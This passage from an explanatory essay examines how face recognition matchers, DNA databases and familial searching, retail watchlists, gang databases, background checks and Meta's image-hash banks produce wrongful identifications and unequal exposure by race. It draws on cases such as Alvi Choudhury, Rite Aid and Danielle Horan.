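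However, the drop from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the forces lost, because both figures include wrong matches as well as right ones. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the rate of correct matches by about seven percentage points. The drop is probably larger with poor camera images, but measuring it would require counting the leads that proved correct. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the tool "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

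The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists what threshold they now use, but the Home Office's *Summary* says that at the police setting, the algorithm finds an enrolled person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, the range where the gaps between groups are large.

At a threshold of 0.8, the formula for larger galleries predicts that 94% of searches for people who aren't in a database of 19 million images would return a match. According to police documents, 56% of all searches returned a potential match, so the formula probably overestimates the rate for the PND. One likely reason is that most probes show white men, who had almost no false matches at that threshold. Another is that blurred camera images may get lower similarity scores against everyone in the database.

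The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, also learned of the bias late. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it said it was disappointed not to have been told earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of it with the same volunteers and the same balanced set of custody photographs. Idemia's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest score for the right person was 3,981, so any threshold between the two gave perfect results for every group.

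This large improvement answers much of the criticism of the old model. The differences between groups were also smaller. At a looser threshold, 5% of all searches for people who weren't in the database returned a false match, but the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The differences between ethnic groups weren't statistically significant because there were so few volunteers.

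But the gap between the two scores may shrink in real use. A gallery a hundred times larger will contain closer lookalikes, which will raise the highest wrong score, and blurred or angled probes will reduce the lowest right one. The perfect result applies to good photographs in a gallery of 180,000 images, and police would need to find out whether a safe threshold still exists with the PND's own records.

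In December 2025 the Home Office said it would test the new algorithm in operation early in 2026. It does not appear to have published results from the operational gallery since then. The inspectorate's November 2026 report still described a system that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at the home in Southampton he shares with his parents. Thames Valley Police were investigating a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city about 100 miles away that he had never visited. A search of the Police National Database (PND) had matched his photograph to security camera footage of the suspect. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on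 the day of the crime. Police held him for almost ten hours and released him at 2 a.m.

Choudhury has a beard, and he says the man in the footage had no facial hair, lighter skin and a bigger nose, and looked about ten years younger. He says the officers who came to interview him said they could tell from the pictures that he wasn't the suspect.

His photograph was in the database because of an earlier mistake. In 2021, when he was a student in Portsmouth, someone attacked him on a night out and police wrongly arrested him. They released him without further action but kept his picture. After the second arrest, they took another.

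Thames Valley Police apologized for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. They said it was based on the officers' own visual assessment after the match, and that racial profiling played no part. But in a reply to Choudhury's complaint, the force accepted that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

We can't tell from one case whether the model's higher error rate for Asian faces caused the match. But if police had deleted his 2021 photograph from the gallery, the search couldn't have returned him, however biased the model was.

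The officers' visual check was also weaker protection than it sounds. The software picks the closest faces among millions, so an officer compares the probe with people already selected for their resemblance to it. The officer's agreement with the software is therefore not independent evidence. In the lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues, closer lookalikes from a larger gallery also misled more of the student witnesses.

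Human checks often fell short of the guidance too. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was only intelligence, and some did too little to corroborate it. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action.

### From arrest to enrollment to arrest

Choudhury's case shows how a false match can add to the gallery of arrest photographs that produced it. An arrest puts a person's photograph in the gallery, which exposes that person to false matches. A false match can then lead to another arrest and another photograph.

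The second photograph adds to the risk of a false match. Police galleries often include several pictures of the same person because this makes a correct match more likely, but it also makes a false match more likely. A recent picture may also resemble new camera footage of a lookalike more closely than an old one does. Choudhury fears further wrongful arrests. He also sometimes needs security clearance for his work and has to answer questions about his record, which he said makes him look "dodgier and dodgier."

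Searching arrest photographs can also perpetuate unequal policing. Suppose two groups of 100,000 people commit crimes at the same rate, and the model recognizes both equally well. Police have arrested and photographed 5% of the first group and 15% of the second. If they then search for suspects from both groups equally often, each enrolled person runs the same risk of a false match. But the second group has 15,000 people enrolled and the first only 5,000, so the second will suffer three times as many false matches, even though the model is equally accurate for both.

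A false match can only identify someone who is already enrolled, so the loop doesn't bring new people into the gallery. They enter through ordinary arrests, and the loop then adds further arrests and photographs to their records. Deleting the photographs of people whom police release without charge would break the loop for people like Choudhury, but not for people with convictions.

Nobody has measured how often this loop occurs. Police documents from November 2025 recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from PND searches, but such arrests may have gone unreported. When Choudhury complained, an officer told him there was no need to raise the matter for wider learning because the use of face recognition was already under review. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says that police don't log their use of these searches, so people may become suspects without learning why.

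### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The United States has more known cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, mostly of Black people. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, from June 2026, puts the number at over a dozen.

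Some of the consequences were severe. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit, after police searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the footage wasn't pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home after being accused of bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never been to.

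Richard Dillon told police in Florida he had been more than 300 miles away when someone tried to lure a child from a McDonald's. The officers disregarded his alibi because software had matched his photograph to an image of the suspect. He was later cleared, and he joined a lawsuit against the police in June 2026.

In several of these cases, the evidence against the match was easy to find. The Federation of American Scientists blames both the technology and the officers who used poor images or made arrests without corroboration. The role of the galleries is less clear. American police may search driver's license photographs or pictures from the internet as well as mugshots, so a person can be wrongly matched without having been arrested before.

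We can't calculate an error rate from the counts either. They include only cases that came to light, and probably miss people who never learned that a search had pointed to them. The New York police made 2,878 arrests that resulted from face recognition in their first five years of using it, so the searches often produce suspects. But the figure doesn't show how many of those suspects were guilty, and it covers one city, whereas the wrongful arrests come from the whole country.

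The racial pattern is just as hard to trace to a single cause. It would result from a model that confuses Black faces more often, a gallery in which Black people are over-represented, or a police force that searches for Black suspects more often. To separate these explanations, researchers would need records of every search, including the make-up of the gallery, the candidates returned and what the officers did next.

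## Does the harm remain when matching is almost perfect, as with DNA?

Wrongful arrests after face searches can come from the matcher, the gallery or the way police use them. Forensic DNA nearly eliminates the first cause, because two unrelated people almost never share a full DNA profile, so an enrolled person runs little risk of a false match. But the make-up of the database still determines whom the police can trace and, through relatives, which families they may investigate.

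### What a DNA search compares

The United States stores and searches DNA profiles using FBI software called the Combined DNA Index System (CODIS). *National and State-Level Datasets of United States Forensic DNA Databases 2001–2025* (Pryor, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) describes how laboratories pass eligible profiles from local databases to state ones and then to a national index. Analysts compare a profile from a crime scene with those of known people and those from other crime scenes. The national index holds over 26.5 million profiles of known people and 1.48 million from crime scenes, according to *CODIS and NDIS Update 2026* (2026), from the human identification conference ISHI.

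A DNA profile records how many times a short stretch of DNA repeats at each of only a few places in the genome, called markers. The number varies from person to person. Everyone inherits one version of each marker from each parent, so a profile lists two numbers per marker. The standard profile had 13 markers until 2017 and now has 20. According to *The Racial Composition of Forensic DNA Databases* (Murphy and Tong, 2020), the national index stores these numbers with codes for the laboratory, the analyst and the sample, but without names or race. The authorities also keep the physical sample so they can retest it.

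A simplified calculation shows why full matches are so reliable. Suppose every marker has five equally common versions, which makes it about as varied as the real ones. Those five versions can form five pairs of the same version and ten mixed pairs. The chance that two unrelated people have the same pair is

5 × (1/25)² + 10 × (2/25)² = 0.072

The chance of a coincidental full match at 13 independent markers is 0.072^13, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. About one in 27 million searches of 26.5 million people would then return a false match. With 20 markers, fewer than one in a quadrillion would. Rohlfs, Fullerton and Weir (2012), in *Familial Identification*, call the chance of such a match "astronomically low", except for identical twins.

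Matches from damaged samples are less reliable. If a laboratory can read only six markers, the same calculation predicts about four false matches in a database of 26.5 million. Based on figures in Grossweiler (2021), partial profiles made up 16% of the crime scene profiles in the national index in July 2021. An analyst in Arizona found many pairs of people in the state's database who matched at nine or ten markers. Some near matches are bound to occur, because a database of 100,000 people contains five billion pairs. But one population geneticist calculated that that many would be highly unlikely, which suggested that the probabilities quoted in court might be wrong.

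Even if every match is correct, an unequal database has unequal effects. The two groups in the face search example commit crimes at the same rate, but 15% of the first group and 5% of the second are enrolled. With DNA, the police will correctly identify three times as many offenders from the first group, and conviction records will then make that group look three times as criminal. An innocent person who left DNA at a burgled house on an ordinary visit may also have to explain it to a detective if enrolled, while an unenrolled visitor won't hear from the police.

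### Who is in the index

The FBI can't report the racial make-up of the national index because it doesn't record race. Murphy and Tong therefore sent public records requests to all 50 states in 2018. Twenty-eight replied, and seven of them supplied racial data covering 5.6 million profiles, about a third of the index. Black people accounted for 23.6% of these profiles, compared with about 13% of the US population. Asian people accounted for less than 1% of the profiles.

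The two researchers also estimated the make-up of every state's database. They looked up which arrests and convictions require a DNA sample, then used the racial mix of people arrested, convicted or imprisoned in that state. By this method, Black people supplied 34.5% of the profiles in the national index, and the police collected their DNA at 2.5 times the rate for white people. For the seven states with real data, the two methods compare as follows:

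| State | Black share of population | Black share of database | Black rate ÷ white rate, from records | Black rate ÷ white rate, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 6.5% | 17% | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Florida | 17% | 35% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Indiana | 9.8% | 26% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Maine | 1.6% | 3.9% | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Nevada | 10% | 25.6% | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| South Dakota | 2.4% | 6% | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Texas | 12.8% | 29.1% | 2.7 | 3.1 |

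Murphy and Tong put the gap at two to three times the white rate, though the records from individual states range from 1.9 to 4.1 times. The two lowest ratios are probably too low because Florida and Nevada seem to have counted most Hispanic people as white, which inflates the white rate. The estimates exceed the records in five of the seven states, so the national figure of 34.5% may be too high. The estimates also rely on rough substitutes, such as prison admissions where a state publishes no conviction data, and can count a person twice after two arrests. The records and the estimates still both show a large gap in the same direction.

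Enrolling people on arrest slightly reduced the skew in the two states that reported arrestees and convicted people separately. In Texas, Black people made up 30% of the convicted people in the database but 18% of the arrestees. In California, the figures were 18% and 14%. A state can make its database more representative by adding people who have not been convicted, but this extends the burden to more people without reducing it for anyone already enrolled.

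More recent figures on race are hard to find. Pryor and colleagues used 11,359 archived web pages to reconstruct the growth of the national index, from 441,181 offender profiles in December 2000 to about 17 million in early 2024. For race, they had to reuse the 2018 records, which they warn are neither nationally representative nor current. By contrast, the UK publishes the ethnic make-up of its DNA database. Black people made up 7.5% of it in the 2018–2020 report, compared with 3.3% of the population of England and Wales in the 2011 census.

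### Profiles from immigration detention

The 2018 records also predate the biggest recent change in who is enrolled. Until 2020, a federal rule let the Department of Homeland Security exempt many immigration detainees from DNA collection. The Justice Department then removed the exemption, according to Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database*. Many immigration detainees face no criminal charge, but police across the country can compare their profiles with evidence from any unsolved crime.

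The number of detainee profiles rose from 23,212 in August 2016 to 3,345,692 in December 2025, according to *Raiding the Genome* (2024, updated August 2026) by the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law. The FBI added 995,123 of these profiles in 2025. Detainees now make up more than 17% of the offender index, up from about 0.2% before the rule change. The center projects that they could exceed a third by 2030 if collection continues at the 2025 pace.

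The center also estimates that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) supplied nearly 920,000 of the profiles added in 2025. ICE doesn't publish a total, so the center subtracted about 75,000 known submissions by border officers from the year's increase. ICE's share may be smaller than this estimate, because the FBI had a backlog of 1.8 million samples in late 2024 and some of the profiles added in 2025 may come from samples that border officers took earlier.

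The government has enrolled some people whom its own rules don't cover. Biometric Update reports that border officers sent the FBI profiles from 492 children under 14 between January 2025 and January 2026, although 14 is the stated minimum age for routine collection. In *Raiding the (U.S. Citizen) Genome* (2025), the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law counted more than 2,000 samples that border officers took from US citizens between 2020 and 2024.

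### How a search reaches people who never gave a sample

When a crime scene profile matches nobody in the database, police in some states can use familial searching, which looks there for a relative of the person who left the DNA. Relatives share more DNA than strangers do, so a close but imperfect match may point to an enrolled person's brother, father or son.

The analyst first looks for enrolled people whose profiles share many versions with the crime scene profile. California's software kept those that shared at least 15 of the 26 versions in a 13-marker profile, according to Kim, Mammo and colleagues (2011), in *Policy implications for familial searching*. The analyst then calculates a likelihood ratio for each candidate:

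LR = P(both profiles, if the two people are relatives) / P(both profiles, if they are unrelated)

A rare shared version is stronger evidence of kinship than a common one. Suppose the crime scene profile has versions A and B of a marker, and an enrolled man has A and C. If the test is for a father and son, the ratio for this marker is 1/(4p), where p is the frequency of A in the population. The ratio is 1.25 if A has a frequency of 20%, and 25 if A has a frequency of 1%. The analyst multiplies the ratios for all the markers.

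Next, the laboratory tests the best candidates' stored samples for markers on the Y chromosome, which a father passes to his sons almost unchanged. A match makes a relationship through the male line much more likely. This step limits the search to men and removes most coincidental matches. California also divides the combined ratio by the size of the database, since a larger database produces more coincidences.

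Police then investigate the candidate's relatives, sometimes by secretly collecting their DNA. A database search for the California serial killer known as the Grim Sleeper led to a man who appeared to be the killer's son. Officers collected a pizza crust that the man's father had discarded, and arrested the father. By 2020, eleven states expressly allowed familial searching, while Maryland and the District of Columbia banned it.

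Familial searching extends the database's racial skew to relatives who aren't in it and so have no record to get deleted. In 2006, Henry Greely and colleagues estimated that such searches could reach 17% of African Americans but only 4% of white Americans. They assumed that Black people made up 40% of the 2.75 million offenders then in the index, or 1.1 million people, and that each offender had five living parents, siblings or children. Counting both offenders and relatives, that gives 6.6 million of about 38 million African Americans, and the same calculation gives 9.9 million of 247 million white Americans.

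The 40% figure came from national felony convictions, and Murphy and Tong's later results suggest it was too high. The estimate also ignores that some relatives are enrolled themselves or are related to several enrolled people. It includes mothers, sisters and daughters, whom a search using the Y chromosome can't identify. But the database is now almost ten times larger. If Black people still made up 23.6% of it, the same arithmetic would give 37.5 million people within reach, about as many as the African American population in 2006. That number can't be taken literally, because overlapping families matter far more in a database this large. No single search can reach all of these people either, as long as states search only their own databases.

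### When a cousin looks like a brother

Familial searching also brings back errors that matching full profiles had almost eliminated. Rohlfs, Murphy and colleagues (2013), in *The Influence of Relatives on the Efficiency and Error Rate of Familial Searching*, tested California's method on simulated people. They generated 100,000 pairs for each kind of relationship in five population groups, using real DNA marker frequencies, and assumed a database of nearly two million profiles.

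The method rarely mistook strangers for relatives. For two unrelated African Americans or two unrelated white Americans, the sibling test gave a false result about once in six million comparisons. But it often mistook more distant male-line relatives for brothers, because they share a Y chromosome too. The table shows how often the test identified each pair as siblings:

| True relationship | African American | White American | Latino | Vietnamese American | Native American |
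|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full siblings | 82% | 79% | 80% | 89% | 93% |
| Half-siblings | 16% | 14% | 14% | 30% | 42% |
| First cousins | 3.3% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 10% | 18% |
| Second cousins | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 7.1% |

If an enrolled man's cousin committed the crime, police may therefore first investigate the man's innocent father and brothers. When their DNA doesn't match, officers who know about this kind of error have reason to move on to uncles, half-brothers and cousins. The simulation doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because that depends on how many relatives of each kind are enrolled.

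The higher rates for Native Americans and Vietnamese Americans come partly from the reference data. California's method calculates the likelihood ratio with marker frequencies for African Americans, white Americans and Latinos only. Suppose version A of a marker has a frequency of 20% in someone's own group, but the analyst assumes 5%. The father-and-son ratio for that marker becomes 5 instead of 1.25. The same error at five markers would make the combined ratio about a thousand times too high, and two strangers may look like relatives.

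In 2012, Rohlfs and colleagues found that this problem was worst for their Navajo sample. The standard markers also vary less among the Navajo, so relatives and strangers were harder to tell apart even with the correct frequencies. Better reference data would therefore reduce the inequality but not remove it. The exact rates are uncertain, partly because the 2013 simulation used Y chromosome data from only 105 Native American and 103 Vietnamese American men.

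The make-up of the database can add to this inequality. Native Americans were 9% of South Dakota's population but 22% of its DNA database in 2018 records. A Native American there is more likely to have a relative in the database, and that relative is more likely to be a misleading match.

### The benefit to victims

DNA databases also help solve serious crimes. The Indiana State Police's *Combined DNA Index System (CODIS) Statistics* (2026) lists 10,512 cases in the state that matches had linked to a potential suspect by August 2026, including 356 homicides and 2,169 sexual assaults. Familial searches have produced suspects in cases with no other leads, and they can help exonerate wrongly convicted people.

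Many of the victims belong to the same communities as the people enrolled, so Kim and colleagues argue that those communities share in the benefit of more convictions. In a law journal article on sexual violence, Marie-Amélie George argues that because most men who sexually assault Black women are Black, a database with more Black men in it will identify more of the attackers.

This is a good argument for keeping the profiles of people likely to commit serious crimes. It is weaker for someone who never offends, because that person's profile helps no victim unless it leads to a relative. A central question is therefore how many crimes each added group of profiles solves, which the published figures don't show. The FBI counts "investigations aided" but not how many ended in a conviction, or which enrolled group produced the match. Maryland publishes outcomes, so other states could too.

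### Enrolling everyone

In 2003, the legal scholars D.H. Kaye and Michael Smith proposed a DNA database of the whole population. This would remove the composition skew and make familial searching largely unnecessary, since police could match DNA directly to the person who left it. Supporters also expect police to use such a database more carefully because it would include powerful people.

Critics such as Tania Simoncelli and Dorothy Roberts reply that the inequality starts with policing. With a universal database, police would still choose which neighborhoods to patrol and which crimes to investigate. Suppose two groups commit crimes equally often, but police test DNA from twice as many of the first group's crimes. If 15% of the first group and 5% of the second are in the database, police will identify six times as many offenders from the first. If everyone is in it, they will still identify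 twice as many. A universal database would remove most of the inequality in this example, but police would have to test DNA more evenly to remove the rest.

A universal database would also expose far more innocent people. The government would hold DNA from about 340 million Americans, most of whom have never been arrested. Full profiles would still be reliable, but a damaged sample with six readable markers would match about 47 people by chance, up from four in the current index. The proposal would equalize exposure by raising everyone's to the level of the most exposed group. Deleting the profiles of people who have not been convicted would lower exposure instead, but would also lose some matches.

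### Genealogy databases have the opposite skew

Police also search databases that people join voluntarily to trace their ancestry. These searches compare hundreds of thousands of points in the genome, so they can find much more distant relatives than CODIS can. Murphy and Tong cite a study of 1.28 million profiles from the genealogy company MyHeritage, about 75% of which belonged to people of northern European descent. People with mainly northern European ancestry were 30% more likely to have a useful match than people with mainly sub-Saharan African ancestry.

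Even a small database of this kind can contain a relative of nearly everyone in a population. The same study estimated that profiles from 3 million Americans of European descent, about 2% of the adults in that group, would include a third cousin or closer relative for more than 99% of the group. People who choose to join can therefore make their cousins traceable without the cousins' consent.

Some scholars argue that police use of genealogy databases could help correct the racial imbalance in CODIS. Searching them would make exposure more equal by making more white people traceable, but Black families would remain just as exposed through CODIS. Murphy has also raised the possibility that frequent genealogy searches will lead lawmakers to loosen the rules on government databases, which would further expose the families already most represented there.

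## What happens when the match is right but the entry is wrong?

In May 2025, staff at a Home Bargains shop in Salford, near Manchester, told Danielle Horan, a regular customer, to leave. At first she thought they were joking. More than a week later, staff at another branch turned her away while she was with her 81-year-old mother. The chain uses Facewatch, a company that keeps a watchlist of suspected shoplifters for retailers and alerts staff when a camera recognizes one of them.

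Horan had to email both companies repeatedly to find out why. Saatchi and Quinn write in *High street chain apologises over facial recognition ban* that Facewatch asked her for a photograph of herself and then sent a report accusing her of leaving two packs of toilet paper, worth £10, in her trolley while she paid for other items. She checked her bank account and confirmed she had paid for them. The companies lifted the ban, apologized and blamed a mistake by shop staff.

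Asian Trader's *Woman faces humiliation as falsely marked as shoplifter* quotes a Facewatch spokesperson saying there was "no error whatsoever with our facial recognition technology". That seems true, since the system picked out the woman whose photograph was on the list. The accusation stored beside her photograph has no effect on the similarity score, so even a perfect test of the matcher can't reveal whether the accusation is true.

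### How many wrongful alerts come from correct matches?

Facewatch claims an audited precision of 99.99%. Precision is the share of alerts in which the person in the shop is the person in the stored photograph.

As an example, assume that a network of shops receives 50,288 alerts a month and that its operator claims 99.98% accuracy, read as the share of correct matches. The number of mismatches is then

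50,288 × 0.0002 ≈ 10

Assume also that 1% of the entries are unjustified and that they set off alerts as often as the others do. The number of alerts that correctly recognize someone who shouldn't be on the list is

50,278 × 0.01 ≈ 500

Correct matches would therefore account for about 98% of the wrongful alerts. Mismatches would account for more of them than correct matches only if fewer than about one entry in 5,000 were unjustified. Raising the operator's precision to 99.99% would reduce the mismatches from ten to five, but the other 500 wrongful alerts would remain.

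The 1% is a guess. Facewatch says complaints are "extremely rare", while Madeleine Stone of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said more than 35 people had complained to the group of being wrongly placed on watchlists, as Asian Trader reports. Neither statement gives an error rate, and both leave out people who never complained. Wrongly listed people may also set off more alerts than thieves do, because they have no reason to stay away, and Horan, for example, was stopped twice.

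Whether an entry is justified also depends on the operator's rules. Big Brother Watch (2026) says an earlier Facewatch policy let shops list people for begging, street drinking and vagrancy. Such an entry could be accurate and still bar someone from buying food because they were poor.

Sometimes the person can't tell which kind of error occurred. TechRadar's *Shaking from head to toe*, from October 2026, describes a woman whom staff ordered out of a Budgens shop and accused of stealing "loads of meat" the week before. She hadn't been there for months. The camera system may have wrongly matched her to someone on the list, or staff may have added the wrong face to the list.

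### Rite Aid's watchlist

A bad entry can also cause mismatches. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, sued the company in December 2023. Rite Aid settled, so the allegations in the complaint (FTC, 2023) were never tested at trial.

According to the complaint, Rite Aid enrolled people it believed had committed or attempted crimes in its stores, and some people police had asked businesses to look out for. It trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the database grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Rite Aid generally kept the images indefinitely.

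Staff took the pictures from security cameras, their phones, driver's licenses and video screens. Company rules called for even lighting and a clear view of the face, without glasses, but staff regularly enrolled faces that were blurred, dark or partly hidden. One employee told the supplier that most images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night.

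When the similarity score passed a threshold, the software sent both pictures and an instruction to an employee's phone, usually without the score. For most entries the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Staff were supposed to call out the enrolled person's name first. By July 2020 most entries had no full name, and many had no name at all.

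Rite Aid employees recorded thousands of false alerts between December 2019 and July 2020, even though they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of all alerts. More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. One entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, across more than 130 stores. Another entry, from a store in the Bronx, set off over 1,000 alerts between mid-May and July 2020, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of those alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match", but Rite Aid kept the entry active.

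Staff acted on many of these alerts. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another case, they called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a photograph of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

The risk also varied by neighborhood. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. By these figures, stores in those other areas were about six times as likely to have face recognition. Alerts were also more likely to have low scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and low-scoring alerts were more often false.

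Several of these faults were in the database. The photographs were poor, names were missing, and Rite Aid kept entries that had repeatedly caused false alerts. The gallery was also larger than necessary. A shoplifter from the Bronx is unlikely to turn up in Los Angeles, but searching for that person there gives every customer another chance of being falsely matched.

Other faults lay in the model and in how Rite Aid used it. The company didn't test the technology or ask either supplier for accuracy results, and it chose a threshold that let weak matches through. It trained staff poorly, and they often took harsher action than the alert instructions specified. Some false alerts probably had several causes. Either a better photograph or a stricter threshold might have stopped the Bronx entry from matching so many strangers.

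The complaint mostly documents mismatches and doesn't estimate how many enrolled people had done nothing wrong. Better photographs would protect customers who merely resemble someone on the list, but not someone like Horan, whom the cameras would recognize even more reliably.

The settlement bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The FTC's announcement says that the company must also delete the images it collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. If it later uses another biometric surveillance system, it must:

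- have proof of accuracy before deployment, and shut the system down if inaccuracy contributes to a risk of harm
- notify people in writing when it enrolls them or acts against them because of an alert
- investigate complaints and answer them in writing
- post clear notices in stores, and delete biometric information within five years

The written notice addresses the problem Horan faced, but it is hard to deliver to someone whose name the company doesn't know. The order also requires a data security program, because the FTC accused Rite Aid of violating an earlier data security order.

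Rite Aid said, "We fundamentally disagree with the facial recognition allegations". Alder reports in The HIPAA Journal that the company said it had piloted the technology in a limited number of stores and ended the pilot before the investigation began.

### Audits of gang databases

Public auditors have examined how many entries are wrong in police databases of suspected gang members. Officers can search these databases by name, without face recognition.

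The California State Auditor (2016) studied how four police agencies used CalGang, a shared statewide database, and found that the agencies couldn't substantiate many of the entries. Of the 100 people whose records the auditor reviewed, the agencies couldn't justify listing 13 of them, according to WitnessLA. Reveal's *California State Auditor* reports error rates of over 20% for the individual criteria that police used to label people as gang members.

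Voice of San Diego (2016) reports that CalGang also listed 42 people as less than a year old when police added them to the database. The stated reason for 28 of these entries was "admitting to being gang members". The birth dates were most likely mistyped, but a simple automatic check would have caught the errors.

If 13% of the entries in the shop example were unjustified, about 6,500 alerts a month would correctly identify someone who shouldn't be listed. Shops may well have fewer unjustified entries, since it's easier to establish whether someone paid for an item than whether they belong to a gang. But the audit suggests that 1% isn't an extreme assumption.

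California's Department of Justice responded by requiring agencies to review every record. In 2022, six years after the audit, the California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendation 12 Responses* still rated this work partially implemented.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Chicago Police Department's “Gang Database”* (2019) found that the police kept gang information in many separate systems, so there was no single database to correct. ProPublica puts the total at 18 or more forms, data warehouses and computer platforms. In an earlier set of 128,000 entries, its reporter found 15 people listed as over 100 years old.

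Officers had also entered "scum bag", "bum" and "black" as people's occupations, according to The Chicago Reporter. Black and Latino people made up 95% of the 134,242 people whom police labeled as gang members during arrests. Without a reliable count of gang members, we can't say how much that share differs from the true one, but errors in the records would mostly affect those groups.

The police department replied that a new system would bring improvements. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's later follow-up, *OIG Finds That CPD Has Made Minimal Progress*, found that the department had done little to build it.

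### Criminal records that belong to someone else

Employers and landlords often buy background checks from private companies. Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart compared these checks with official records for 101 people in New Jersey who had each faced at least one criminal charge. Accurso describes the study in detail in *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives*.

For each person, the researchers obtained the official state record, a background check from a federally regulated company, and a report from an unregulated "people search" website. They used the state record as the baseline because it links charges to people by fingerprint. They also interviewed the participants about their records.

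| | Regulated background check | People search website |
|---|---|---|
| Official charges missing from the report | 672 of 1,323 (50.8%) | 1,065 of 1,323 (80.5%) |
| Reported charges absent from the state record | 472 of 1,123 (42.0%) | 715 of 973 (73.5%) |

About 60% of participants had at least one false charge on the regulated check, and 50% had one on the unregulated report. At least 90% were missing a charge on each type of report.

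One man had worked for the same company for almost 30 years when it began running background checks on current employees and fired him. His state record showed one misdemeanor assault, but the check listed 11 charges, including seven counts of drug trafficking. He then lost a new job over another man's conviction for assaulting a police officer. The two men shared a name, a birthday and three of the last four digits of their Social Security numbers.

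In a statement quoted by HR Dive, Stewart said that part of the problem is that companies link records by name and birth date instead of by fingerprint. The original mistake is therefore often a false match. That matching error becomes an entry error in the next system, so an employer who looks up the right applicant receives a report that includes somebody else's crimes.

Accurso cites a warning from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, that name-only matching is more likely to mistake Black, Hispanic and Asian people for someone else because surnames are less varied in those groups.

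The percentages don't apply to the general public. The study was small, drew its participants from legal aid referrals, and left out people who had never been charged. The state records used as the baseline can also contain mistakes, and a New Jersey record may omit genuine charges from other states, so some of the extra charges could be real.

### One cartoon and every copy of it

Social media companies keep reference databases of prohibited images. Meta, which owns Facebook, calls its databases Media Matching Service banks. Software turns each banned image into a string of data called a hash, compares posts with the stored hashes and can remove any match automatically. A reviewer's decision, right or wrong, can then be applied to a huge number of posts.

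In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon, drawn to resemble the national police crest, of officers beating someone. Sixteen months later, Meta removed it because it matched an entry in a bank of images related to criminal organizations. The match was correct, but a reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake. Meta said two reviewers had to agree before an image could be added to this type of bank.

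The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the body that reviews Meta's moderation, reports that Meta also removed identical images posted by other people. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals (98%). Each successful appeal restored a post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could trigger more removals. The appeals automatically alerted Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. Meta corrected it only after the board took up the case.

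Meta says in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it expects more of its teams to adopt a "circuit breaker", which pauses action on an image after a small number of successful appeals. This would correct the entry as well as the individual posts. Meta declined to publish error rates for each bank, arguing that they could confuse people without context and that later steps may fix earlier errors. In the Colombian case, however, reviewers recognized the mistake 210 times without correcting the bank.

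### Why wrong entries persist

An operator can delete a wrong entry quickly, but first someone has to discover it and reach a person with the authority to remove it.

Facewatch lists people across all the shops that use it in an area, according to Big Brother Watch's *My mum is “scared to go shopping alone”*, so one employee's mistake can bar someone from many stores. The consequences could become more serious. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the company planned to alert police about four seconds after a listed person entered a shop.

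Deleting the original entry may not be enough when other organizations hold copies. StateScoop reports that Chicago's police shared gang information with more than 500 other agencies, including immigration authorities. Meta also shares a database of image hashes with other technology companies, according to CDT (2022), although the cartoon was probably in one of Meta's own banks.

People can't challenge an entry they don't know about. Rite Aid told employees not to reveal that it used face recognition. The ACLU of Southern California notes that police in Los Angeles and Santa Ana failed to give proper notice for more than 70% of the 129 juvenile records that the auditor reviewed. Facewatch tells shops to put up signs, but when the BBC asked 50 people leaving Home Bargains stores, only five knew that the system was in use. Even shoppers who see a clear sign don't learn from it whether they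 are on the watchlist.

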